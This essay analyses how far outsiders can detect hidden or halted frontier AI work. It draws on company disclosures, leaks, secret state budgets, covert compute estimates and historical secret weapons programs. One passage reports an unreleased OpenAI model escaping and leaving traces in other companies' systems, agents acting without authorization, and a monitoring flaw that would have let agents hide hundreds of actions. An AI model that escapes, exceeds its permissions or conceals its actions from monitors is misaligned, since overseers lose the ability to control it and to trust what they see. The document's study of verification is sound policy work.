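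An outsider following Anthropic's releases could not have made this estimate with any confidence, and even METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much of the argument is missing but cannot check it.

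METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company had said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from numbers in the private report. The public statement was defensible, but it suggested a lower figure than Anthropic's private estimate.

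Release dates become a worse guide to a company's current capabilities when its pace of progress doubles. Suppose the company always releases its models six months after finishing them. After the doubling, the public is behind by what used to be a year's progress instead of six months', although the delay is the same. Improvement that looks steady to the company's staff then reaches everyone else in larger jumps.

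### Job notices, departures, papers and leaks

If a developer stopped capabilities research, it should eventually stop advertising for people to do it. Job notices are public and easy to count, but companies leave old ones up and fill many posts without advertising. Anthropic needed no notices to move more than 100 model builders to safety work. A fall in hiring has also become ambiguous in the past few years, because a developer needs fewer junior researchers if its AI models do their work. A drop in notices could therefore mean that research has stopped or that it has sped up.

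Departures are more informative when the people leaving explain why. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns and, on the day its shares began trading, spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside its headquarters. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. A resignation over work going too fast is good evidence that the work was still going on at the time. If the work had really stopped, an observer would instead expect ambitious researchers to move to companies where they could still train large models. Either kind of departure would rarely be public in a state program.

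Scientific papers used to be a good guide to what a laboratory was working on. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and the compute used to train it, and in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some of its papers on generative AI for six months. When secrecy is the normal policy, a drop in publications is poor evidence that work has stopped. It can still be revealing when people suddenly stop publishing on one subject, as physicists did in the 1940s. Papers are more reliable for confirming that research continues, as DeepSeek's steady output did during its long gap.

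Leaks can be fast and specific. Altman's remarks to his staff about a safety pause reached *Bloomberg*. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to Delaney and Acharya. But true leaks circulate alongside false ones. In the last weekend of November 2026, rumors spread among industry insiders that Anthropic had found a way for AI to defeat encryption. The company did not confirm them, and some experts dismissed parts of them as exaggerated or mistaken. Within a week, on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses in cryptography and restricted access to the details. The rumors therefore had a real basis and deserved attention before they were confirmed, although the companies described no immediate threat to the public.

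### Whether AI workers make secrecy cheaper

AI developers may soon need fewer employees, which would leave fewer people who could leak information. The 2025 essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* applies this to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do most AI research and quickly surpass people in every field. Its author thinks a company could keep an intelligence explosion secret, even without government help, and calls this "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

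The argument is that a company in this position would gain more from using its best model for research than from selling it. It might also want to avoid alarming its government, provoking its competitors or attracting thieves. Today it would struggle to hide such a large project, because hundreds of employees would know. If AI systems did most of the work, a small group could direct it, and the company could monitor and restrict the AI systems far more closely than it could human staff.

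The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know about the project. Suppose each of them has an independent 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 92% with 500 people and 12% with 25. A year without a leak would therefore multiply the odds that the project had stopped by about 12 in the first case and by only 1.1 in the second. Real people don't leak independently, and each person's chance of leaking would probably rise if they believed that something dangerous was happening. But a company that told only 25 people would choose its most loyal ones, which would lower that chance.

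Money is an obvious obstacle to hidden research. The essay's main guess is that it would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. It notes that private investors have financed projects on that scale, such as the Channel Tunnel (about $21 billion in today's money) and the Gorgon gas project in Australia ($54 billion), but those investors knew what they were paying for. Safe Superintelligence raised about $3 billion without a product, well short of the range. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its public offering, but from buyers who had seen its products and accounts. It is therefore easier to fund hidden research through a visible business, which can sell weaker models while keeping its best one to itself.

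A developer might also need customers so that it can train its next model on their interactions with the current one. The essay concedes that this makes secrecy less likely. It also considers whether someone might notice a company running far more compute than its public products need. Anthropic's accounts show that less than a third of its spending on compute already goes to serving customers, so such an excess would not stand out. A commenter on the essay objects that competition limits the rewards of secrecy, because cheap models a step behind the best are often good enough. The commenter adds that if only one or two companies could attempt such secrecy, governments would at least know which ones to watch.

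An employee who did speak out might not be believed, since people have been overstating AI progress for years. Another commenter suggests that a company could exploit this by staging false leaks. The remedy proposed in the same discussion is better evidence, such as logs of a model doing research on its own, or internal correspondence too extensive to fake easily.

Events in 2026 weaken the assumption that AI workers keep secrets well. The unreleased OpenAI model that escaped in July left evidence in two other companies' systems, and OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. The company's monitoring was also incomplete. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, BNN Bloomberg reports. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the flaws affecting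 its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

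## What a state can hide and what still shows

A company can keep its AI work secret only through physical security and employment contracts. A state can also change disclosure laws, leave a project out of its public budget, exempt a building from permits, and imprison an employee for talking to a reporter. These powers remove most of the kinds of documents and conversations that reveal what companies are doing. But a secret project's chips still need electricity, and foreign satellite operators don't have to follow the state's laws.

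### Secret budgets

The United States publishes very little about its secret spending, though more than most countries do. Congress funds intelligence through two budgets. The National Intelligence Program pays for the CIA and other work that serves the whole government, and the Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that supports military operations. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), a 2007 law requires the director to publish the national program's total within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that no law requires the same for the military program, although the defense secretary has disclosed its yearly totals back to 2007.

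The administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program for fiscal 2027, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). It requested $50.0 billion for the Military Intelligence Program, according to the *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* from the Department of War (now also a name for the Defense Department). The totals for 2024 and 2025 come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Budget Data*.

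| Fiscal year | National program ($ billion) | Military program ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, appropriated | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| 2025, appropriated | 73.3 | 27.8 | 101.1 |
| 2026, requested | 81.9 | 33.6 | 115.5 |
| 2027, requested | 81.9 | 50.0 | 131.9 |

The request for the military program rose by $16.4 billion, or 49%, in one year, and the department keeps the reasons classified. The increase would buy about five months of compute at the rate Anthropic was spending in the third quarter of 2026, but it could also pay for satellites. If the government canceled a secret AI project, growth in another program could hide the saving just as easily.

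Both totals leave out a lot of secret military work. The armed services fund classified aircraft and other weapons from their research and procurement budgets, sometimes under a line labeled only "classified programs". The Energy Department's laboratories, which run some of the government's most powerful supercomputers, get most of their money from a separate budget. A government AI project could be funded from any of these budgets.

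Agencies' published accounts of past spending are also less reliable than a company's. Since 2018 a federal accounting standard has allowed agencies to alter their public financial statements to protect classified information, for instance by moving an organization from one agency's accounts to another's. A listed company that misled its investors this way could face prosecution for fraud.

Some details of secret programs still become public. DSIAC's *AI arms race*, a page from a Pentagon-sponsored information center, carries an article about a secret military effort to use AI to anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers. A few details of the effort were public, but the press had largely missed it.

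China publishes a defense total every year with little detail, and outsiders disagree about how much it omits. The official budget for 2024 was 1.67 trillion yuan, or roughly $230 billion. The Pentagon estimated that China spent between $330 billion and $450 billion that year, while the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated $314 billion. A study from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated $711 billion for 2022, which other scholars rejected as far too high. Analysts disagree partly about what to count, such as paramilitary police and military research, and partly about how to adjust for China's lower wages and prices.

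The Pentagon's estimate alone gives a range for China's military spending that is $120 billion wide, about three times what Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its late-2026 rate. China could start or end a frontier AI effort without moving its military spending outside that range.

### Secret programs, sites and staff

In the United States, a person needs both a clearance and a work-related need to see classified information. A special access program adds stricter limits for information the government considers exceptionally vulnerable, and only people approved for that program may enter it. The government may acknowledge a program but keep its details secret, or keep its existence secret too. For the most sensitive programs, the defense secretary can waive the usual reports to Congress and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee, so almost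 nobody in Congress could say whether such a program had stopped.

US agencies normally have to advertise large purchases and let companies compete for them. They can skip both steps if disclosing what they need would compromise national security. The purchase may still show up in the seller's accounts. A listed company that sold billions of dollars' worth of servers to a secret customer would have to include the revenue, though it could leave the customer unnamed. China's armed forces publish some of their tenders. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick use these tenders as evidence of what AI the military wants.

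Federal buildings generally don't need local building permits, but a government data center would normally need an air quality permit for its backup generators, as a private one would. The president can exempt a federal site from many pollution rules for a year at a time if the country's "paramount interest" requires it. In the 1990s, workers from Area 51, a secret air base near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued over the burning of toxic waste there. President Clinton responded in 1995 by exempting the base from any waste law that might force the government to reveal secrets, and his successors kept renewing the exemption. The government published these exemptions, which named the Air Force's site near Groom Lake and so confirmed that the base existed.

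A state can use guards and closed airspace to keep people away from its AI sites. The U.S. government can also restrict what American satellite companies photograph, but it has no such power over foreign companies.

Secrecy makes a project harder to see but also slows it, because staff are harder to replace than permits. A US clearance generally requires citizenship and an investigation that can take many months. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Some have since become US citizens, but a classified American program would probably have to do without many of the others.

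Under the US Espionage Act, leaking defense secrets can bring ten years in prison per count, and passing them to a foreign government can bring a life sentence or death. Reality Winner, a contractor at the National Security Agency, received more than five years for sending one report to a news site. Jack Teixeira, an airman who posted classified documents in an online chat group, received 15 years. Chinese state television reported in 2016 that a court had sentenced a computer technician to death for selling secrets from a cryptography institute.

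These punishments deter many people, but Winner and Teixeira leaked anyway. If the threat of prison cuts each person's yearly chance of leaking from the 0.5% used earlier to 0.05%, the chance of at least one leak a year among 500 people falls from 92% to 22%. If the program needs 5,000 people, including builders and guards, the chance rises back to 92%, so a small secret team is much less likely to have a leak than a large one under the same laws.

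### What happens to each trace

| Trace a company leaves | Effect of state secrecy | What an outsider may still find |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Removes it | A yearly budget total, sometimes a disputed one |
| Contracts and tenders | Moves it | Unexplained revenue in a supplier's accounts |
| Reports under AI laws | Removes it | Almost nothing; the EU's AI Act, for example, exempts military systems |
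| Product releases | Removes it | New abilities in weapons or cyberattacks, perhaps years later |
| Permits | Shrinks it | Published exemptions, or records of new power lines nearby |
| Buildings, power and heat | Moves it | Construction on a base, cooling equipment, grid upgrades |
| Chips | Moves it | A gap between the chips made and the chips with known owners |
| Job notices and papers | Shrinks it | Vague notices for cleared staff, researchers who stop publishing |
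| Specialists | Shrinks it | Well-known people who leave their employers without saying why |
| Leaks | Shrinks it | Rare reports that are hard to confirm |

When a state hides its program, outsiders lose traces that would have helped to show what it was doing, and the traces that remain mostly show how much computing it could do. Of the four kinds of stop, only a halt to construction stays reasonably easy to check from outside. For the other three, the detection probability, d, depends mainly on spies, intercepted communications and leaks.

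Power use is the hardest physical trace to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and suggests monitoring power grids and off-grid generation for unexplained demand. But it notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to generate substantial power in secret. Building a data center underground would hide its roof and cooling fans from cameras. Methods that detect digging may still find the site, but may not distinguish a data center from any other tunnel.

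AI chips give off heat, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists infrared images among the ways to find a hidden site. The report says such methods would probably work poorly against data centers that are underwater, or otherwise hidden and well protected by secrecy. It also suggests questioning suppliers, since a data center needs many specialized parts besides its AI chips. A state may therefore have to conceal several kinds of purchase.

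A site's size affects whether outsiders can detect it more than its ownership does. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that outsiders could still detect most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, chiefly by satellite, but that detection becomes intractable as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s would draw about 13 MW. A 2023 estimate found between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, counting only those labeled as data centers, so hundreds of ordinary sites would look similar.

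A state can't completely hide its recruitment of specialists, because it has to hire them from the universities and companies that trained them. A rival can notice when several leave at once, although they might be leaving to start a company. A program that hires little-known young graduates is harder to detect this way.

### An estimate of what China could hide

The AI Futures Project has made one of the few public estimates of how large a covert AI project could be. Its *AI 2040*, published on July 9, 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments track down the world's AI chips and move them to licensed sites that each side can audit. A supplement estimates how many chips China could keep back.

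In the supplement, the group assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. On those assumptions, the group estimated, as mentioned earlier, that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without unambiguous evidence reaching the United States. This is an 80% interval, so the group sees a one-in-five chance that the true share lies outside it. Unambiguous evidence is a demanding standard, since American officials might strongly suspect a diversion that they couldn't prove.

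Readers have quoted two sizes for the hidden project, 1.5 million and 500,000 H100-equivalents. The larger is the median estimate of what China could divert, and it does not yet account for detection, according to a reply in the comments on AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up to the scenario. The smaller is the size of the covert project in one branch of the story. The world in that story has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the estimate's interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is 0.75% of the total, and the story's figure is 0.25%. The two figures are compatible, but a reader who knows only the story will picture a project a third as large as the median estimate.

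The group's reassurance comes from comparing the covert project with everyone else. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, 200 times as much compute as a project with 500,000 would have. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower (with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8). If the same relation holds for larger cuts, then

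slowdown = (ratio of compute)^0.78, because 10^0.78 ≈ 6.

A ratio of 200 slows a covert project by a factor of about 60, and the ratio of 67 for a project with 1.5 million slows it by a factor of about 26. An intelligence explosion that took the legal projects one year would therefore take the covert ones about 60 and 26 years. With the most pessimistic value in the interval, 3.5, the larger covert project would need only about ten years.

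This extrapolation is rough, and the group's estimate of more than a decade doesn't depend on it. A covert project could also start from methods others had discovered. Plan A makes AI research public, so new methods would reach a secret laboratory almost as easily as a legal one. The plan therefore limits new methods and lets legal projects advance mainly by adding chips, which a covert project can't copy.

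In the group's account, the United States could trace chips through the records of their makers and buyers while they were being diverted to a covert project. The project would then have to stay hidden for years, and the group thinks one with 500,000 H100-equivalents would very probably be discovered. By 2040 in the scenario, working lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing their owners' secrets also make both governments very confident that no covert project exists. The group puts the chance that such a project stays hidden and advances fast enough to win at less than 10% in this scenario.

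### Why the estimate may be too low

Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, reports that many of the scenario's authors had different intuitions about covert projects while writing. Larsen, a co-author, thinks more work could significantly improve the analysis and asks what governments could do soon to make such projects less viable. The published interval should therefore be read as a divided team's current best guess.

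The estimate assumes that the United States will track chips much better than it has so far. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled to China is about 3% of that total, more than twice the 1.4% at the top of the group's range. Many of the smuggled chips probably went to ordinary companies, where a later search could find them. But 1.4% of the world total would be only 280,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates China has.

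A covert project may be harder to detect from its power supply than its size suggests. At the efficiency of Stargate Abilene, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 400 MW, and with Chinese chips like those at Horinger they might need 1,300 MW. A single large aluminum smelter can draw several hundred megawatts, so a state that reused an industrial power supply might not need a conspicuous new connection. The conversion could still be visible, because a data center needs different buildings and cooling from a smelter.

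Better algorithms are a more serious problem for the estimate. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 500,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about six days. That is more computation than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 Claude models. A hidden project of that size is small only compared with the huge legal projects of 2029. A reader of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* argues that researchers will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which restricting giant data centers would achieve little.

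Another reader replies that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on a lot of compute, which would leave a small project far behind. Larsen lists the effect of restricting large experiments among the open questions, so the 90% figure is not settled. If an efficient method appeared and both governments knew of it, each could run it in secret on chips that the other had not found. The deal would then depend on each government being too afraid of the technology to use it.

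A covert project might also be worth running even with little chance of winning. One commenter points out that China would gain from the deal itself, because it slows the United States. The group doesn't account for this gain when it argues that a chance of victory below 10% makes cheating pointless. An American government that expected its own secret project to stay hidden could reason the same way.

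### The case that clusters are hard to hide

Some people who have studied the problem are less worried about hidden clusters. According to *Introducing Plan A*, most of the chips are in data centers the size of small cities, which use entire power plants' worth of electricity. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, report that about 99% of AI compute is in large sites that owners could declare. They also relay the view that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up with legal projects.

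A covert project may also become harder to hide the longer it runs. One critic of the group's analysis believes that most AI chips fail after about five years. If so, a project that needs ten years would have to keep finding new chips under a deal that tracks every chip made, and each delivery would give the other side another chance to notice. Even if just a tenth of the chips failed each year, only about 35% would still work after ten years.

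On this view, a modern cluster is harder to conceal than the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and the US government built whole towns for them in remote places. But there were no satellites to photograph the towns, wartime censors kept the subject out of the newspapers, and the government controlled most of the specialized production. A covert AI project today would have to build its cluster in view of commercial satellites, which photograph much of the world every day. Unless its state can make advanced chips at home, it would also depend on a few foreign companies, and analysts already count those companies' sales.

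The purpose of a covert AI site would be harder to identify than that of a 1940s uranium plant or reactor. Those plants and reactors were unlike anything else in the world, so a spy who got a good look at one would have known it was something new. A covert AI project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could spread them over 50 ordinary-looking sites of 10,000 each.

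## How well past secret state programs were detected

The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from the American public until August 1945, but a spy had told Moscow in 1941 about the British research that came before it. Other secret weapons programs went undetected for 3 to 18 years. These cases allow a rough estimate of d, the annual probability of detection. They also show that rivals seldom believed a state that really had stopped its program.

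### The Manhattan Project and the missing papers

The Manhattan Project employed 125,000 people at its peak, but many more could have revealed it. High turnover brought the total to about 485,000 by August 1945, or one American in 250, according to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Nearly all of them knew only their own small task. Most Americans were astonished to learn of the project, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*.

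The Manhattan Project had more than 1,500 leaks, most of them due to careless talk, according to its declassified official history (Federation of American Scientists, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, 2014). In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and judged it harmless.

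The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, noticed that articles on uranium had vanished from foreign journals, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. He inferred from this that the American bomb project existed. The editors of *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, were holding back papers relevant to the bomb and published them only in 1946 (APS News, 2024). In April 1942 Flerov wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet nuclear research.

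At that point there was almost nothing else to see. A reader of Wellerstein's article quotes monthly figures from an official history, and these put spending for all of 1942 at about $16 million, less than 1% of the project's eventual total of $2.2 billion. The army had not yet bought the land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where it would enrich uranium for the bomb.

Thinner journals alone did not indicate a bomb program. TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of research journals and that *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one, but many physicists had also left for other war work, such as radar. Flerov's evidence was stronger because one subject had disappeared from the journals soon after physicists in several countries had been eagerly publishing on it.

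Stalin may never have seen the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Moscow already had better information from the MAUD report, in which British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible. A spy, almost certainly the British civil servant John Cairncross, had passed it on. The historian David Holloway says in the museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the report arrived in October 1941 and that nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap because the material from this group of spies was too good. Stalin ordered a modest research project on September 28, 1942, almost a year after the report arrived.

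Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had a few thousand staff and at least four Soviet spies. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) notes that the fourth, an Army technician, became publicly known only in 2019. Four spies in about two years is roughly 0.05% to 0.1% of the staff a year, close to the 0.05% assumed earlier for people who face prison if they talk. Despite these spies, Holloway has found no evidence that Stalin knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan.

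Germany never detected the Manhattan Project. Its leading nuclear physicist, Werner Heisenberg, was in British custody when he heard the news of Hiroshima, and at first he did not believe it.

The United States did little better at tracking the Soviet bomb program. Holloway (1996) writes that it knew the Soviet Union wanted a bomb but had very little information about its progress. Some of its best clues came from the intercepted letters of German scientists whom the Soviets had taken east. CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* reports that these letters were far more useful than attempts to penetrate institutes in East Germany. A CIA memorandum of September 20, 1949, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, although the Soviet Union had tested one on August 29 and an American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from it.

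### Eighteen years of Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was already expanding its biological weapons program when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons, in April 1972. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes a top-secret 1971 edict that ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the wider program had nearly 50 institutes and factories, plus five military sites.

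The Soviet Union classified its biological weapons program more highly than its nuclear weapons because the Biological Weapons Convention made the program illegal. Researchers interviewed senior Soviet military planners at length between 1990 and 1993, and the two resulting volumes do not contain the word "biological".

The first strong sign of the Soviet biological weapons program came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people downwind of a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists accepted this. In September 1988 the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* called the US government's evidence of Soviet violations, including its account of Sverdlovsk, "largely discredited".

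About a year later Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described the whole system. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) dates the defection to late October 1989, while Zilinskas puts it in March. With either date, outsiders took about 18 years to learn how large the program was.

The Soviet biological weapons program continued after Western governments learned of it. The American and British ambassadors protested in May 1990, and the next day a senior official sent the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, a memo that gave even him a misleading history of the program. Western experts visited some sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the work to stop, but The Spectator (1993) soon reported signs that people were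 disobeying him. According to Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet biological weapons program* (2012), the United States and Britain never obtained clear evidence that Gorbachev's attempt to end the program had succeeded.

### Iraq before 1991 and Iran's Fordow plant

Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium after Israel bombed its main reactor in 1981. The program grew to several thousand staff, and inspectors eventually linked more than 20 sites to it. When the 1991 Gulf War began, American planners had only two nuclear sites on their target list.

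Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN agency, visited Iraq throughout its secret program. In November 1990 they checked its declared reactor fuel and found all of it in place. They did not inspect undeclared buildings at the same site, where Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment. Allison and Herzog note that the program's discovery exposed undeclared sites and foreign purchasing as loopholes, and that the IAEA later gained broader inspection rights in countries that consent to them.

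Analysts also overlooked Iraq's enrichment method. Iraq had built calutrons, the huge electromagnetic machines that enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in the 1940s. Other countries had abandoned them as inefficient, so hardly anyone was looking for them. An Iraqi who defected after the country lost the war described the machines in June 1991, about nine years after the program began. Later that month, Iraqi guards fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks hauling the machines away.

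Outsiders found Iran's Fordow plant before Iran could use it. Iran built Fordow inside a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines used to enrich uranium. The tunnels were visible to satellites, but tunnels can also store ordinary weapons, and American officials said they had followed the site for several years before they were sure of its purpose. On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA about the plant, probably because it had realized that others knew about it. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed it publicly.

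Fordow did not start enriching uranium until December 2011. Construction seems to have begun in earnest in 2006 or 2007, so discovery took at most about three years. The three governments have never published the evidence that showed what the tunnels were for. They also had a head start, because an opposition group had exposed another secret Iranian enrichment plant in 2002 and intelligence services were watching the country closely.

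### Three states that really stopped

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program on November 25, 1969. The United States destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign reporters. In August 1972 it showed the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, around former weapons laboratories that it was turning over to cancer research. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. According to Zilinskas, the KGB kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons, usually claiming that the work had moved to universities and private companies.

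In the late 1960s, the US government ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological program. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says the campaign may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their biological weapons work. In 1970, a US Army journal also published a speculative article on weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. A similar article in the Soviet Union would almost always have signaled official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers may have read this one the same way.

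Zilinskas also believes that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the American program was over, but didn't necessarily tell the people who made decisions. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to get money for new weapons. A government can therefore have good evidence that a program has ended and still act as if it had no such evidence.

Iraq also mostly stopped its banned weapons programs after the 1991 war. It ended its nuclear program and destroyed most of its banned weapons, many of them in secret and with few records. It kept lying about its past weapons and did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons programs and expanding some of them. UN inspectors returned that November and visited hundreds of sites. In March 2003 the IAEA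 reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear program, and the United States and its allies invaded later that month. The American-led team that then searched the country concluded in 2004 that the nuclear program had ended in 1991 and that Iraq had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

The 1991 failure helps explain the 2003 failure. Analysts who had once missed an entire enrichment program had reason to set d low and to give little weight to finding nothing. Some took missing evidence as a sign of skillful concealment, so inspections that found nothing could not help Iraq's case. An Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, also raised a false alarm by telling German intelligence about mobile germ laboratories he had made up.

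South Africa's government approved work on a nuclear explosive in 1974 and eventually built six bombs, with a few hundred people working on them at a time. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a site for underground tests in the Kalahari Desert, and American pictures confirmed it. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the program ended in 1990 but did not admit that the bombs had existed until March 1993, after they had been dismantled.

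De Klerk then let inspectors go wherever they asked. South Africa had shredded its bomb designs but kept the operating records of its enrichment plant, which the IAEA used to calculate how much bomb-grade uranium the plant could have made. The first calculations did not balance. The inspectors worked through the records until they were satisfied, and by September 1993 they had found no sign that any part of the program survived. Few states that claim to have stopped have as little reason to keep a bomb as South Africa did. De Klerk's government was negotiating an end to white rule and wanted to end the country's isolation.

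### A rough detection rate

| Program and observer | Scale | What the observer saw first | Time to discovery | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, by the Soviet Union | About 485,000 people | A stolen British report | Weeks or months | Spies |
| Manhattan Project, by Germany | The same | Nothing it understood | None in about 3 years | News of Hiroshima |
| Soviet biological weapons, by the West | More than 50 sites | An anthrax outbreak | About 18 years | A defector |
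| Iraqi enrichment, by the West and the IAEA | More than 20 sites | Declared sites and some purchases | About 9 years | A defector, then inspectors |
| Fordow, by the West | One plant | Tunnels | At most about 3 years | Unpublished intelligence |
| South African bombs, by both superpowers | A few hundred people at a time | A test site | About 3 years | Satellite pictures |

If the first discovery counts as immediate, the table shows five discoveries in 36 years of watching, or about 0.14 a year. This gives an annual detection probability (d) of 13%. One year without a discovery would then raise an observer's confidence that work had stopped from 50% to 53%, and ten such years would raise it to 80%. A covert project that needed six months would have a 93% chance of finishing undetected.

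With so few cases, d could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 25%, even if the cases were a random sample. But these are the famous cases, and the list leaves out any program that nobody found. Still, the d of 30% used earlier for a military base looks high.

Of the three true stops, only South Africa's was quickly believed abroad.

### Insiders, cover stories and old lies

Human sources revealed more about past secret state programs than satellite images did. A spy exposed the British bomb project, and defectors exposed the Soviet and Iraqi programs. Satellite images settled only the South African case, where the site had no plausible peaceful use, though they also showed where to look at Fordow.

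Human sources can also be wrong, and governments have trouble telling which ones to trust. Beria doubted a true report because it was so good. American officials accepted Curveball's false account even though the CIA had never questioned him directly. The Iraqi defector of 1991 was more useful because inspectors could look for the machines he described. Pasechnik could describe his own institute and its sister institutes, but even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know what the leadership had decided.

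Sites and equipment with more than one possible use led observers to miss real weapons programs and to suspect ones that did not exist. The Soviet organization Biopreparat hid a biological weapons program by posing as a civilian drug maker. After the United States ended its own biological weapons program, Soviet officials suspected that ordinary university laboratories were continuing it. In 2002, American analysts wrongly concluded that aluminum tubes Iraq had bought for artillery rockets were meant for uranium centrifuges.

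States that had lied about their weapons programs were much harder to believe when they later told the truth. Iraq had hidden so much before 1991 that almost nobody accepted its denials in 2003. South Africa had also lied about its bombs, but it convinced inspectors by giving them records they could check against its uranium.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Electricity use is a less reliable clue to a secret AI data center than the data center's size suggests. Reed calculates in *Kilowatts to Kilotons* that Oak Ridge drew an average of 269 MW in August 1945, about 0.9% of American electricity. The hidden cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents discussed earlier would need more power, between 400 and 1,300 MW. But China generates over 10 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, so the cluster would use about 0.04% to 0.1% of the national supply.

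*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to evade each detection method. For example, a state could put a data center inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment is normal, and pump the heat into a large body of water.

The concentrated chip supply should help observers more, although a similar hope failed in the 1940s. In December 1945 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union had known of few deposits of its own that summer, but according to Holloway it found very large ones in its zone of Germany in 1946. Advanced chips, unlike uranium, have to be manufactured, and a factory for making them takes years to build and equip. But Huawei's sales suggest that a state that loses access to foreign chips will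 work hard to make its own.

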